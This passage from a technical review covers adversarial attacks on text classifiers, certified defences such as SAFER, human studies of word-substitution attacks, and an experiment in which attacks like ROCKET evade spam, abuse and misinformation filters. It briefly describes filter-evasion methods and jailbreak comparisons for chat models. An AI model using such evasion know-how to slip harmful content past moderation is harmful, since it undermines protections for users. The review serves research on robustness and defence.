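For each position in the text, the method takes the embeddings of the original word and all its permitted synonyms, and records the lowest and highest values in each dimension. It then calculates the range of outputs the first layer could produce from those values, and repeats this for each later layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no combination of swaps can change the answer. One such pass can replace the 12 quintillion checks needed for the earlier 20-word sentence.

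But the ranges include combinations that no real word has. Suppose "good" is represented by (6, 4) and its only synonym, "fine", by (3, 2). A simple classifier subtracts the second number from the first and calls the text positive if the result is above zero. "Good" scores 2 and "fine" scores 1, so the swap doesn't change the label. But the method uses only the range of each number, 3 to 6 for the first and 2 to 4 for the second. The lowest score these ranges allow is 3 − 4 = −1, so the method fails to certify a model that no permitted swap can fool. In a deep network, this overestimation can build up from layer to layer.

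Developers therefore train the network to keep its ranges narrow, which somewhat lowers its accuracy on unaltered text. In the comparison by Bouri and colleagues, a convolutional network trained this way classified 81.7% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 89.7% for the same kind of network with standard training. Under the PWWS attack, however, its accuracy was 75.9%, while the standard network's was 0.6%.

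Ye and colleagues note that the method is also limited because it needs whole-word vectors as inputs, while BERT and most later language models split words into pieces. A word and its synonym may split into different numbers of pieces, so the method has no fixed list of positions to put ranges on.

### Randomized smoothing

SAFER, a method by Ye and colleagues, does not use the network's internals. It builds a new classifier from an existing one, f. Given a text, the new classifier produces many random versions by replacing words with related ones, runs f on each, and returns the most common label. This is randomized smoothing, which researchers first developed mainly for images.

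The certificate uses two sets for each word x: the attacker's synonym set S(x), and a usually larger pool P(x) from which the defender draws random replacements. The other symbols are:

- g(X, c): the probability that f returns label c when every word of text X is replaced by a random draw from its pool
- q(x): the smallest share of P(x) that also belongs to P(x′), for any synonym x′ the attacker could put in place of x
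- R: the number of words the attacker may change
- Q: 1 minus the product of the R smallest values of q(x) in the text

If y is the correct label and b the runner-up, SAFER certifies the text when

g(X, y) − g(X, b) − 2Q > 0

When an attacker replaces x with x′, the defender draws from P(x′) instead of P(x). If the two pools share 90% of their words, nine draws in ten could have come from either pool, so the swap doesn't affect them. With two swaps, 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the random texts remain unaffected, and the attacker can influence at most 19% of the votes. Q counts double because, in the worst case, all of those votes move from the correct label to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by twice 19 points.

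Suppose that f votes 75% for "positive" and 25% for "negative", and that every overlap is 0.9 (invented numbers):

| Swaps allowed (R) | Votes at risk (Q) | 0.75 − 0.25 − 2Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.271 | −0.042 |

SAFER can certify this text against two swaps but not three. The correct label keeps at least 56% of the vote after two swaps, but could fall to 47.9% after three. A successful three-word attack may not exist, but the votes aren't enough to rule one out. Ye and colleagues also prove that nobody can improve the bound without more information about the model, because some other model with the same votes would fail in exactly this way.

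The example makes their main setting look hopeless, since they let the attacker change every word. Even if the vote is unanimous, Q has to stay below 0.5, which requires an average overlap above 99.6% in a 200-word review.

To build the pool for a word x, SAFER follows chains of synonyms from x and collects every word it can reach. If the resulting cluster has no more than 100 words, the whole cluster becomes the pool for each of its members. Those pools are then identical, so their overlap is exactly 1. SAFER is robust to swaps within the cluster because its vote no longer distinguishes between the words.

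SAFER randomly replaces words with others from a pool, and too large a pool makes the classifier less accurate. With pools of at most 20 words, a convolutional network got 88.5% of IMDB reviews right and SAFER could certify 65.6%. With at most 100 words, the figures were 88.1% and 81.2%. With at most 1,000, they fell to 67.5% and 65.1% because the random replacements had changed many reviews too much for the network to classify them correctly.

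The 81.2% compares with 79.7% for Jia's method and 78.7% for Po-Sen Huang's on the same kind of network. On Amazon reviews, SAFER certified 24.9%, against 14.0% and 12.4% for the other two, which is a clear improvement but still leaves about three reviews in four without a guarantee. SAFER also works on BERT, where it certified 87.4% of IMDB reviews. In the same study, TextFooler cut an ordinary BERT model's accuracy from 91% to 20.1%.

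The guarantee holds only with a stated level of confidence, such as 99%, because a computer can't try every random version of a text and has to estimate the votes from a sample. It also applies only to the voting classifier, so a company that wants the protection has to run its model many times on every text.

### Certificates since 2025

Newer methods extend these ideas to other kinds of change and to larger models. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) uses random deletion to cover inserted and deleted words as well as replaced ones. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies smoothing to ChatGPT-3.5, which is accessible only through queries. Bouri and colleagues bound how sharply a network's output can change, extending an earlier method from *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025).

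| Work | Models and data | Permitted changes | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | BERT, convolutional networks; IMDB, Amazon | Any number of swaps between words with an embedding similarity of at least 0.8 | 87.4% certified accuracy (BERT, IMDB) |
| Huang and colleagues | RoBERTa; Yelp, IMDB, spam, unreliable news | A limited number of insertions, deletions and replacements, using any words | Certificates cover over 50% more edits on average than earlier methods |
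| Wang and colleagues | ChatGPT-3.5; film reviews, news topics, school math problems | A limited number of swaps, with synonyms from WordNet, embeddings and specialist word lists | Average of 1.58, 3.51 and 1.16 words |
| Bouri and colleagues | Convolutional and recurrent networks; IMDB, Yahoo! Answers | Any number of swaps to the 8 nearest words within an embedding distance of 0.5 | 90.7% accuracy under attack (Yahoo!) |

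Bouri and colleagues call their 90.7% "certified robust accuracy", but it is a convolutional network's accuracy against one attack, PSO, which searches for good combinations of swaps. Other attacks might succeed where PSO fails, and the paper doesn't report the share of texts on which its bound rules out every successful swap.

The bound itself is a theorem. If a swap changes the input numbers by δ, an output F changes by at most

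Σⱼ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

where M caps the slope of F with respect to each input and T caps its curvature, meaning how fast the slope changes. The earlier method used only M. Bouri and colleagues say that adding T gives tighter guarantees, but it can't do so through this formula. M caps the slope everywhere, so the first sum is already a valid limit, and adding a second positive term only raises it. Penalizing curvature during training may well produce a sturdier network, but that is an experimental finding.

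The experimental comparison also has a problem, because it sets equal limits on the attacker but the scores don't share a denominator. Bouri and colleagues measure accuracy under attack only on texts the model classified correctly beforehand. Their network got just 63.3% of the Yahoo! questions right before any attack, so its 90.7% score under attack comes to about 57% of all questions. Their 2025 method has a clean accuracy of 72.8% and scores 67.3% under the same attack. Every older defense in the comparison scores lower under attack than on clean text, as it must if the figures count all the texts, while the new method scores 27 points higher. If the older figures do count all the texts, the new method is about 10 points behind its predecessor instead of 23 ahead. If all the figures follow the stated rule, it leads by roughly 57% to 49% of all questions.

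Wang and colleagues' figures for ChatGPT-3.5 are closer to estimates than guarantees. Their method first has a language model shorten the text to its most important words, and the certificate covers swaps in the shortened version. But a swap in the original could change which words are kept. The formula also includes a user-supplied stability factor between 0 and 1, and halving it halves the vote margin a certificate requires.

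The proof also seems to have a gap. It assumes that the original and altered texts become identical once the changed words are hidden. But the program then fills each hidden position with a synonym of the word that was there, and if the attacker has replaced that word, the synonyms can differ.

Huang and colleagues' classifier doesn't need a synonym table. It classifies versions of the text with many words deleted at random, then takes a vote. If an attacker inserts three words and the deletion rate is 90%, all three are deleted 72.9% of the time, and the model then receives only text it might have received from the original. Long texts can lose more words and still make sense, so the method raises the deletion rate with length. Two of the four tasks, detecting spam and unreliable news, have obvious adversaries.

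That paper reports an increase of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the median number of texts a certificate covers, which amounts to only four or five extra word replacements in a 200-word text with a vocabulary of 50,000 words. A single replacement in such a text already gives 10 million possible texts, and each further one multiplies the total by several million.

Without a substitution table, the certificate also covers edits that reverse the meaning. It guarantees that a review gets the same label with or without an inserted "not". Keeping the same label may be right for a long email with many other signs of spam, but it is often wrong for a one-line review. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that counting edits is only a proxy for preserving meaning.

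Researchers have taken a similar approach with chat models. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) cites work from 2023 that certifies such models against added suffixes and insertions by randomly deleting tokens (words or pieces of words). The paper also describes a defense that scrambles characters instead. Its guarantee holds only if an attack stops working once more than a certain number of its characters change, which the analysis assumes rather than proves.

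### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate based on a synonym table covers only the words in the table, which usually omits misspellings, slang and newly invented code words. Ye and colleagues call the use of such words the "out-of-list attack" and leave it to future work. As a crude remedy, they suggest adding a placeholder for unknown words to every synonym set. Bouri and colleagues observe that many certified defenses also depend on the defender knowing which table the attacker will use, which is often unrealistic.

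Insertions and rewording are outside the set too. A developer could certify every text in a test collection against synonym swaps and still not know how the model handles abuse with "peace" added at the end, or a paragraph reworded by a chatbot. Each certificate is also specific to one text, so it doesn't cover the next message a spammer writes.

A bad entry in the table can turn the guarantee into a proof that the model is wrong. *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a positive review that begins "I love the way that it took chances", in which BERT-Attack changed "love" to "hate". If a table listed those two words as synonyms, a certificate for the review would prove that the model calls both versions positive, and this error would count in the model's favor.

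The synonym chains in Ye and colleagues' method raise a milder version of this concern. Each link joins two similar words, but the words at the ends of a long chain may have little in common. SAFER still treats them as interchangeable if they fall in the same small cluster. Only human readers can judge how often the listed words are not synonyms.

### Other limits that allow comparison

Fair comparison needs a limit on the attacker, which can be something other than a synonym table. Chen and Gao, who also led the 2022 critique of imperceptibility, propose testing each model against eight kinds of change, including typos, lookalike letters, synonyms, altered word order and irrelevant text added at the end. They drop the requirement that changes be imperceptible, because real users make visible typos all the time. Instead, they set a degree of change, such as the share of characters or words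 altered, and score the model separately at each degree.

They also report a worst-case score, which counts a text as a success only if the model gets every tested version right, and an average score, which is the share of versions it gets right. For RoBERTa-base on short film reviews, with typos in 5% of the characters, the average was 90.1% and the worst case 35.5%. The model got only about one in ten versions wrong, but for nearly two-thirds of the reviews it got at least one of a hundred or more versions wrong. Fixed rules produced the typos without any information from the model, so someone who sees only its decisions could do the same. The larger RoBERTa model did better on both scores, with an average of 92.2% and a worst case of 42.9%.

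How much damage a given degree of change does to a text depends on the kind of attack. Chen and colleagues had three annotators judge 50 successful attacks of each kind at each degree. A text counted as valid only if it kept both the original label and the meaning behind it. At a degree of 5%, 96% of the typo attacks were valid, compared with 44% of the synonym attacks. At 50%, 6% of the typo attacks and 14% of the synonym attacks were valid, compared with 86% of the attacks using lookalike letters.

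Chen and colleagues respond by giving more weight to small degrees of change, counting each score about twice as much as the score at the next degree up. That helps with typos, which are nearly all valid when there are few of them. It doesn't fix the synonym score, because more than half of the successful synonym attacks were invalid even at the lowest degree they checked. Their method is better suited to comparing two models on one kind of change than to deciding whether a model handles typos or synonyms better.

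In 2024, Boreiko and colleagues proposed comparing jailbreaks of chat models under two limits. The first caps how improbable the prompt may be according to an n-gram model, which estimates from a large body of text how often short sequences of words occur. The second caps the computation an attack may use. Neither limit ties the prompt to an original text, so the attacker can write any request that isn't too close to gibberish. Real attackers have no reason to respect the first limit unless the company running the model filters out improbable prompts. But with both limits in place, researchers can tell whether a new jailbreak method is better than an old one or just had more computing time and more freedom to produce nonsense.

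## Human judgement studies: are the substitutions noticed?

Tests and certificates based on word substitution assume that the words an attacker swaps in are good replacements. Several groups have checked this by showing altered texts to people. Readers suspect that most of the texts have been altered, and they seldom agree that a given swap keeps the meaning. But for some attacks, including TextFooler, they still choose the original label almost as often as for unaltered texts.

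### From "recommend" to "urge"

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example of a film review that reads "I highly recommend it." PWWS takes its replacements from WordNet, which lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. When "recommend" means expressing a good opinion, as it does here, the only synonym WordNet lists is "commend". When it means pushing for something, as a travel agent might recommend staying at home, the synonyms are "urge" and "advocate". PWWS ignores the senses and treats all three words as candidates.

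PWWS then keeps the candidate that most lowers the victim model's confidence in the correct label. Suppose the model is 95% confident that the review is positive, 93% with "commend" and 70% with "urge" (invented numbers). PWWS will choose "urge". A true synonym is unlikely to change the model's prediction, so a search for damaging words tends to pass over the best synonyms. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, found that all four attacks they studied favored less similar words.

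"I highly urge it" doesn't keep the original's meaning, and it sounds odd, so the swap fails a test of meaning and probably fails a test of naturalness. It passes a test of validity, because most readers would probably still call the review positive.

To find out how common such swaps are, Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 successful PWWS attacks on a BERT model that sorts news by topic. PWWS swapped 26,600 words in these attacks, but only 5,398 of the replacements (about 20%) were synonyms for the right sense of the original word. About 75% were synonyms for some other sense, and most of the rest were different forms of the same word, such as a verb in another tense.

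No person judged these swaps. A program assigned a sense to each original word, and such programs make mistakes. WordNet also splits some words into senses so close that a synonym for one also works for another. The share of acceptable swaps could therefore be well above 20%.

Other sources of candidates look even worse by this measure. Among 30 candidates from counter-fitted embeddings, Chiang and Lee found an average of 0.22 synonyms for the right sense of the word and 1.01 for another sense. Among BERT's 30 best guesses for a hidden word, the averages were 0.08 and 0.36. But WordNet doesn't list every word that would fit, and nobody rated the candidates it left out.

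### Do readers suspect anything?

Morris and colleagues mixed short film reviews altered by TextFooler with unaltered ones and asked crowd workers (people paid for small online tasks) whether each text was real or computer-altered. The workers were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They identified 57% of the altered texts and mistook 18.6% of the originals for altered ones.

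*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* describes a larger survey, in which 378 adults judged the output of nine attacks on film and business reviews of at most 50 words. In the first part, each participant saw five altered and five unaltered texts, one at a time, without the originals for comparison. Participants judged 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the unaltered ones to be computer-altered. The figure for altered texts from TextFooler was 61.5%, close to the 57% in the earlier study.

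These numbers probably overstate how suspicious people are in ordinary life. The researchers told participants at the start of the questionnaire that a program had replaced words in some of the texts, but a shopper reading reviews gets no such warning. Participants were also more suspicious of texts with more changed words, and the study may have overrepresented these texts. The researchers sampled evenly across degrees of alteration, up to 40% of the words, while attacks may produce lightly altered texts more often.

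Even with the warning, people missed about four altered texts in ten. When they suspected a text, they picked out only 45% of the altered words. In a separate task, where the researchers told them how many words had changed, they found 52%.

Suspicion was closely related to whether the text made sense. Participants suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they rated "not clear", but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear", which is close to the 21.4% for all unaltered texts. Suspecting that a program had tampered with a text may also have led participants to rate it as less clear. Still, an attacker who reads the altered texts and discards the unclear ones could probably avoid much of the suspicion.

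The survey's findings on grammar are stranger. Participants reportedly suspected altered texts with grammar errors less often than those without, and more heavily altered texts had fewer errors. A coding mistake may explain both findings. Participants were asked whether the text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the researchers counted "yes" as a report of errors, then participants actually suspected texts with errors more often, and more heavily altered texts had more errors. An automatic grammar checker found more errors in the heavily altered texts, which fits this explanation.

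### Do the swaps keep the meaning?

Morris and colleagues showed workers the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and asked whether the changes "preserve the original meaning". For each combination of attack method and dataset, ten workers rated each of 100 successful attacks. On a scale where 3 is "not sure" and 4 is "agree", TextFooler averaged 3.28, and GeneticAttack, an older method that uses a genetic algorithm to choose word swaps, averaged 2.70.

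Ratings depend on how the question is worded. Morris and colleagues warn that people asked how "similar" two passages are will give high ratings to passages that share most of their words, even when the meanings differ. Attack developers have often asked the question this way.

They also report that 38% of the altered texts contained new grammatical errors, as judged by LanguageTool, an automatic grammar checker, rather than by readers. The rate was 50% for TextFooler and 32% for GeneticAttack. Some of the errors are ones people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick" in place of "a grating, emaciated flick".

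Hauser and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate individual word swaps, 100 from each of four attacks on BERT. Workers saw each swap in a fragment of about 11 words, with the changed word highlighted, and rated how much they agreed that the meaning was preserved. The researchers counted a swap as valid if its average rating was at least 5 out of 7 ("somewhat agree"). Only 24% of TextFooler's swaps met that threshold, as did 3% of those by BAE, an attack that uses BERT to propose words.

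They counted an attack as valid only if every one of its swaps was valid. If a share v of swaps is valid and p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, the expected share of valid attacks is

Σᵢ p(i) · vⁱ

With v at 24%, an attack has a 24% chance of being valid if it changes one word, 5.8% if it changes two, and 1.4% if it changes three. Averaged over the number of words the attacks changed, the estimated share of successful attacks that were valid is about 4% for TextFooler and about 1% for BAE. The widely quoted finding that 96 to 99% of attacks don't preserve meaning is therefore extrapolated from single swaps, since nobody rated the complete texts.

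The formula assumes that the swaps in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that it therefore overestimates the share of valid attacks, since people who see several changes at once are probably less willing to say that the meaning is preserved. But valid swaps may also cluster, because some texts have many words with good synonyms. If TextFooler's valid swaps all fell in the same texts, roughly 24% of its attacks would be valid instead of 4%. Most attacks fail this standard either way, but the exact share is uncertain.

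### Do readers still give the same label?

Participants in the survey gave 71.86% of the altered texts the right label, meaning that of the original in the dataset. They therefore mislabeled about 28%, far fewer than the 96 to 99% of attacks that Hauser and colleagues call invalid. Four attacks appear in both studies:

| Attack | Swaps that keep the meaning (Hauser and colleagues) | Texts given the original label (survey) | Texts suspected (survey) |
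|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| BAE | 3% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| None (unaltered texts) | | 88.8% | 21.4% |

The first two columns rank the attacks in the same order, so the studies don't contradict each other, but they apply different standards. Hauser and colleagues reject an attack if a single word has shifted in meaning, while the question in the survey is only whether the whole review is positive or negative. "I highly urge it" fails the first test but probably passes the second. The survey's participants drew this distinction too. When they compared TextFooler's texts with the originals, they rated the preservation of meaning at just 2.47 out of 4, between "somehow" and "almost".

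Of the four attacks, BAE raised the least suspicion and most often changed the label readers gave the text. It chooses words that fit the sentence, so the altered review can read naturally but have a different meaning.

People also mislabeled 11% of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points of the 28%. The share of texts that the attacks damaged is larger, because readers of a damaged text sometimes still pick the original label. If damage leaves readers guessing, they pick that label half the time, and about 44% of the texts would have to be damaged to produce a 17-point difference. If the meaning is clearly reversed, about 22% would be enough. The results for BAE and a similar attack called CLARE, both at 55.4%, look more like guessing.

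The survey found no statistically significant loss of validity for four of the nine attacks, including TextFooler. There may still have been a loss, because each attack received only about 210 labels, and a real drop of five points would often go undetected in a sample that small. But TextFooler's measured drop was 2.9 points, so any loss is likely to be modest.

Attack developers' own checks tend to be much smaller. According to the survey paper, TextFooler's used two people and BERT-Attack's used three. In a later check, for *TF-Attack* (2024), ten crowd workers correctly labeled 93% of the original IMDB reviews and 87% of the altered ones. The researchers threw out ratings that differed widely from the others, which may have made the attack look better, but the six-point drop is similar to those for the better attacks in the survey.

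Checking the label is right when a tester only wants to know whether the model made a mistake. But an unchanged label doesn't always mean that an attacker's message survived, because changing one name or number can ruin a leaked document without changing its topic. Sentiment is also unusually easy to preserve, since a review often expresses its verdict several times.

### Why software lets bad swaps through

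All these attacks except PWWS use software to reject bad candidates. Chiang and Lee tested the usual filters on news articles and found that each misses some kinds of bad candidates.

The first is a minimum similarity between the embeddings of the two words. Chiang and Lee scored how well this similarity separates right-sense synonyms from other kinds of replacement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.98 against antonyms, which counter-fitting is designed to push away. Against synonyms for the wrong sense it scored only 0.63, so it would probably accept "urge". Against other forms of the same word it scored 0.43, worse than chance. A stricter threshold therefore favors "recommends" over "commend", even where "recommends" is ungrammatical.

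Bad substitutions can also easily pass a sentence encoder's similarity check. When Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words per article with random common words, the average similarity stayed above roughly 0.80, and attacks often set their minimum at about 0.85 or lower. Replacing words with antonyms gave about the same similarity as replacing them with synonyms. The score mostly reflects that the two passages share nearly all their words, much like the ratings from crowd workers who were asked about similarity. Even a strict limit helps little. BAE requires a similarity of 0.936, and its swaps still got the worst ratings from Hauser and colleagues' workers.

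Grammar checkers miss errors too. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 sentences in which LanguageTool found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence to the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per sentence.

A filter that is itself a language model can be fooled just as the victim model can. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) shows this with a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence describes two bearded men sitting side by side, and the second says "Two men are sitting down." The model correctly answers that the second follows from the first, and when the second becomes "Two women are standing down", it correctly changes its answer to a contradiction. But the Universal Sentence Encoder, the filter TextFooler uses, rates the two versions as similar enough to pass, so an automatic test would record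 a successful attack even though the model was right both times.

Morris measured how often similarity filters can be fooled by attacking them directly, replacing at least three words with antonyms while trying to keep the similarity high. At any given threshold, ordinary synonym attacks on the victim model succeeded over twice as often as antonym attacks on the filter. Morris takes this as a sign that most successful attacks may expose real errors by the victim, but the comparison doesn't establish that, because no person checked the ordinary successes and some of them will have passed the filter by mistake. It does show that the filters are of some use. The Universal Sentence Encoder did better than BERTScore, a newer similarity measure, in all nine comparisons.

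### How many attacks survive stricter checks?

To tighten TextFooler's filters, Morris and colleagues asked people to rate pairs of words and pairs of passages, and looked for the similarity at which the average answer was "agree". It was 0.9 for words, compared with TextFooler's 0.5, and 0.98 for passages, measured with a different encoder. They combined these thresholds with a grammar check by LanguageTool and called the result TFAdjusted.

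People rated the new attack's texts at about 4 out of 5 for preserving meaning, and could tell altered from unaltered texts only 58.8% of the time. The attack also mostly stopped working:

| Dataset | TextFooler's success rate | TFAdjusted's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
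| MNLI (the same task, more varied text) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The word threshold accounted for most of the drop in the success rate. Without it, the rate rose to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar checker added less than two points. TFAdjusted's reported rate of new grammatical errors is zero, but only because every text had already passed LanguageTool's check. Chiang and Lee found that many of TFAdjusted's swaps are ungrammatical changes of verb form that LanguageTool misses.

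Hauser and colleagues object that such strict thresholds also reject many swaps that people accept. The survey supports this objection. If readers label TextFooler's texts nearly as well as the originals, many of its successes against small models like BERT were real errors, even though the wording had drifted. The drop of more than 70 points is how far TextFooler's success rate falls when its swaps must preserve meaning and grammar, not the share of its successes that had the wrong label.

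Hauser and colleagues strengthened the model rather than changing the attacks. During training, they added copies of each text with important words replaced by loosely similar ones. To classify a text, they made eight versions with 40% of the eligible words replaced at random and added up the model's scores, a method close to SAFER's vote. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 3.9% on news and from 90.5% to 4.4% on Yelp reviews, while ordinary accuracy fell by less than one point.

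Their claim that success falls below 5% covers the other attacks only in a weakened form. They first required those attacks to use words with a similarity of at least 0.5. Before any defense, that requirement alone cut the success rate on news from 65.0% to 16.4% for PWWS and from 79.4% to 20.7% for BERT-Attack. The defender also used the attacker's similarity threshold, which a real defender wouldn't know.

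In *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), Wang, Xu and colleagues built a benchmark, AdvGLUE, by running 14 kinds of attack on five standard language tasks. Five trained annotators labeled each altered text from the automatic attacks, and the researchers kept it only if at least four chose the original label.

The benchmark paper reports that around 90% of the altered texts were invalid or ambiguous, but that total includes texts no annotator saw. An automatic stage had already removed 60 to 80%, either because the text didn't fool all three of the models used to build the benchmark or because the attack had changed too much of the text. Of the texts that reached the annotators, 30 to 40% were rejected because annotators disagreed and another 20 to 30% because the label had changed. So people still rejected between 50 and 70% of the texts they were shown.

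Annotators found swapped words harder to judge than misspellings. On film-review sentiment, their agreement before filtering was 0.20 for TextFooler, which swaps words, and 0.50 for TextBugger, which introduces typos (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In the finished benchmark, the best of ten models scored only 66.7% on the TextFooler examples. Some word substitutions therefore mislead many models even though several readers still give the text its original label. The benchmark can't show how often substitution works, because it contains only texts that had already fooled three related models.

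### The same check on 2026 models

Lan and colleagues replaced most human labeling with their check by two language models, which they applied to 10,093 texts altered in attacks on Jev. The check cut the attack success rate on Jev from 69.7% to 36.6%. It cut the rate from 49.1% to 20.0% on KEV, another decision model that received the same texts without further search.

These totals combine character, word and sentence attacks with altered sensor readings, and count a success if any one of them works. The results for single methods on Jev are more useful here. TextFooler and SememePSO swap words, while Charmer edits individual characters. As a baseline, the researchers also had a language model paraphrase each text four times, with no information from Jev. Each cell shows the success rate before and after the check:

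| Task | TextFooler | SememePSO | Charmer | Four paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 30.6% → 12.2% | 64.3% → 13.3% | 94.9% → 59.2% | 2.0% → 1.0% |
| Knowledge questions | 83.8% → 6.9% | 92.2% → 19.1% | 95.1% → 28.4% | 2.0% → 1.0% |
| Detecting prompt injection | 34.8% → 15.7% | 37.1% → 21.3% | 92.1% → 56.2% | 1.1% → 1.1% |
| Text-message spam | 11.3% → 2.1% | 23.7% → 8.2% | 83.5% → 50.5% | 5.2% → 0.0% |

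On all four tasks, word swaps expose more errors than ordinary rewording, so the search does find errors that rewording misses. On other tasks, it adds little. On a test of whether models account for negation when choosing a relevant passage, TextFooler's success rate fell from 95.9% to 4.1%, the same as the rate for the four paraphrases. On predicting market prices, its success rate fell from 85.9% to 2.8%, compared with 7.0% for the paraphrases.

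The check rejected 60% of TextFooler's sentiment attacks, while the survey's readers mislabeled 14%. The standards differ, since a text passed the check only if both models labeled it correctly. The victim models differ too. The survey's texts came from attacks on DistilBERT, a small model that often misclassifies a text after a mild change. Since an attack stops as soon as the victim errs, a stronger victim may fail only once the text is badly damaged. If so, the share of invalid successes will grow as models improve, and label checks will matter more.

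Neither the label check nor these success rates measure naturalness. The checking models did the task but did not assess whether the text looked strange. Lan and colleagues did have people review every altered text in their final benchmark, but there were only 141.

### Bad word lists or a bad threat model?

Someone who supports the word-substitution threat model could accept all these findings and argue that they discredit only certain attacks. Morris and colleagues take roughly this view, arguing that researchers should separate the search method from the constraints and fix the constraints. Chiang and Lee suggest taking word senses into account, using encoders that are sensitive to small changes, and having people check the results.

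The reply's logic is sound. A list that offers "urge" for "recommend" is bad, and better lists are possible. Stricter attacks can still expose real mistakes. TFAdjusted, for example, exposed one that BERT makes when "film" is changed to "films".

But repairing the lists makes the threat model less plausible as an account of real attackers. TFAdjusted failed on 85 to 95% of the texts it tried. A more thorough search hardly helped. On short film reviews, GeneticAttack's search method raised the success rate from 10.6% to 12.0%, but increased the average number of queries per text from 27 to 4,432. Charmer's character edits, by contrast, worked on about half the spam messages in the tests on Jev, even after the label check. Word substitutions that keep the meaning succeed far less often than the early attacks, whose success rates of 85% and more made word substitution look like an urgent danger.

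Better lists may not help much with training either. Morris and colleagues retrained BERT with 7,382 of TextFooler's altered reviews, and separately with 825 of TFAdjusted's. The TextFooler examples slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews and the TFAdjusted ones slightly raised it, but neither set made the model significantly more robust to the two attacks. The comparison is uneven because TFAdjusted, the stricter attack, supplied far fewer examples.

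Developers who certify models face a similar choice. SAFER treats words as synonyms at a similarity of 0.8, but the people who rated word pairs for Morris and colleagues agreed, on average, that meaning was preserved only at about 0.9 or above. A developer who adopted the higher threshold could claim more credibly that every certified text deserves its label. Certified accuracy would probably also rise, because the attacker would have fewer words to choose from, but the guarantee would cover fewer of the texts that somebody might send.

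## Controlled experiments with more realistic attackers

An attacker with a real goal has no need of a better word list and can do without one entirely. Chen and colleagues built an experiment around such an attacker in 2022, to back their objection to imperceptibility. They call the collection of test data Advbench. It covers five tasks with two datasets each:

- Misinformation: LUN and SATNews, which mix ordinary news with satire and, in LUN, hoaxes and propaganda.
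- Fake reviews: Amazon-LB and CGFake.
- Abuse: HSOL (tweets) and Jigsaw2018 (Wikipedia comments).
- Spam email: Enron and SpamAssassin.
- Confidential business information: EDENCE and FAS, both drawn from the emails of the energy company Enron.

Some of the labels only roughly match the threat. The satire in SATNews comes from sites that openly call it satire, so its writers have no filter to evade. Amazon-LB records whether a review is verified, which isn't the same as whether it is honest.

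The victim model was always BERT-base, which classified between 92.1% and 99.7% of the unaltered texts correctly. Attackers saw only its decisions. Chen and colleagues compared their own attack, ROCKET, with TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack, SememePSO and DeepWordBug, a 2018 attack that alters letters inside words. ROCKET's changes are not meant to be subtle. It pads the text with words typical of harmless messages, then makes random typo-like changes to a few words at a time and resubmits the text until the filter accepts it or the attack reaches its limit. It uses no synonym list or language model.

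### Success rates and queries

Each cell below gives the attack success rate and the average number of queries. The DeepWordBug results use the higher of its two strength settings.

| Dataset | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug | ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw2018 (abuse) | 12.5%, 202 | 40.4%, 451 | 57.6%, 46 | 64.2%, 79 |
| HSOL (abuse) | 10.4%, 78 | 56.8%, 139 | 85.4%, 22 | 72.4%, 19 |
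| CGFake (fake reviews) | 18.2%, 360 | 94.6%, 401 | 68.8%, 75 | 97.2%, 37 |
| EDENCE (confidential) | 23.9%, 95 | 90.3%, 141 | 79.9%, 27 | 84.5%, 21 |
| SATNews (satire) | 2.9%, 1,889 | 30.6%, 5,102 | 1.9%, 431 | 4.4%, 324 |
| Enron (spam) | 0.1%, 682 | 1.4%, 2,955 | 0.0%, 182 | 6.5%, 57 |

BERT-Attack has the highest success rate on five of the ten datasets and ROCKET on four, but ROCKET used fewer queries than every word-substitution attack on all ten. Even on SATNews, where BERT-Attack succeeded seven times as often, ROCKET used fewer queries per success. If the averages include failed attempts, ROCKET used about 7,400 queries for each satirical article it got through, and BERT-Attack about 16,700. Both seem like more queries than a person would make.

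No attack succeeded on more than 6.5% of the texts in either spam dataset. Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to decision-only access and the distinct features of security tasks, but length may matter as much. ROCKET's success rate was at most 7.2% on the four spam and misinformation datasets, whose texts average roughly 300 words or more, and at least 38.7% on the other six, whose texts average about 100 words or fewer. A long email gives the filter many signs of spam, so a few changes are unlikely to flip the decision.

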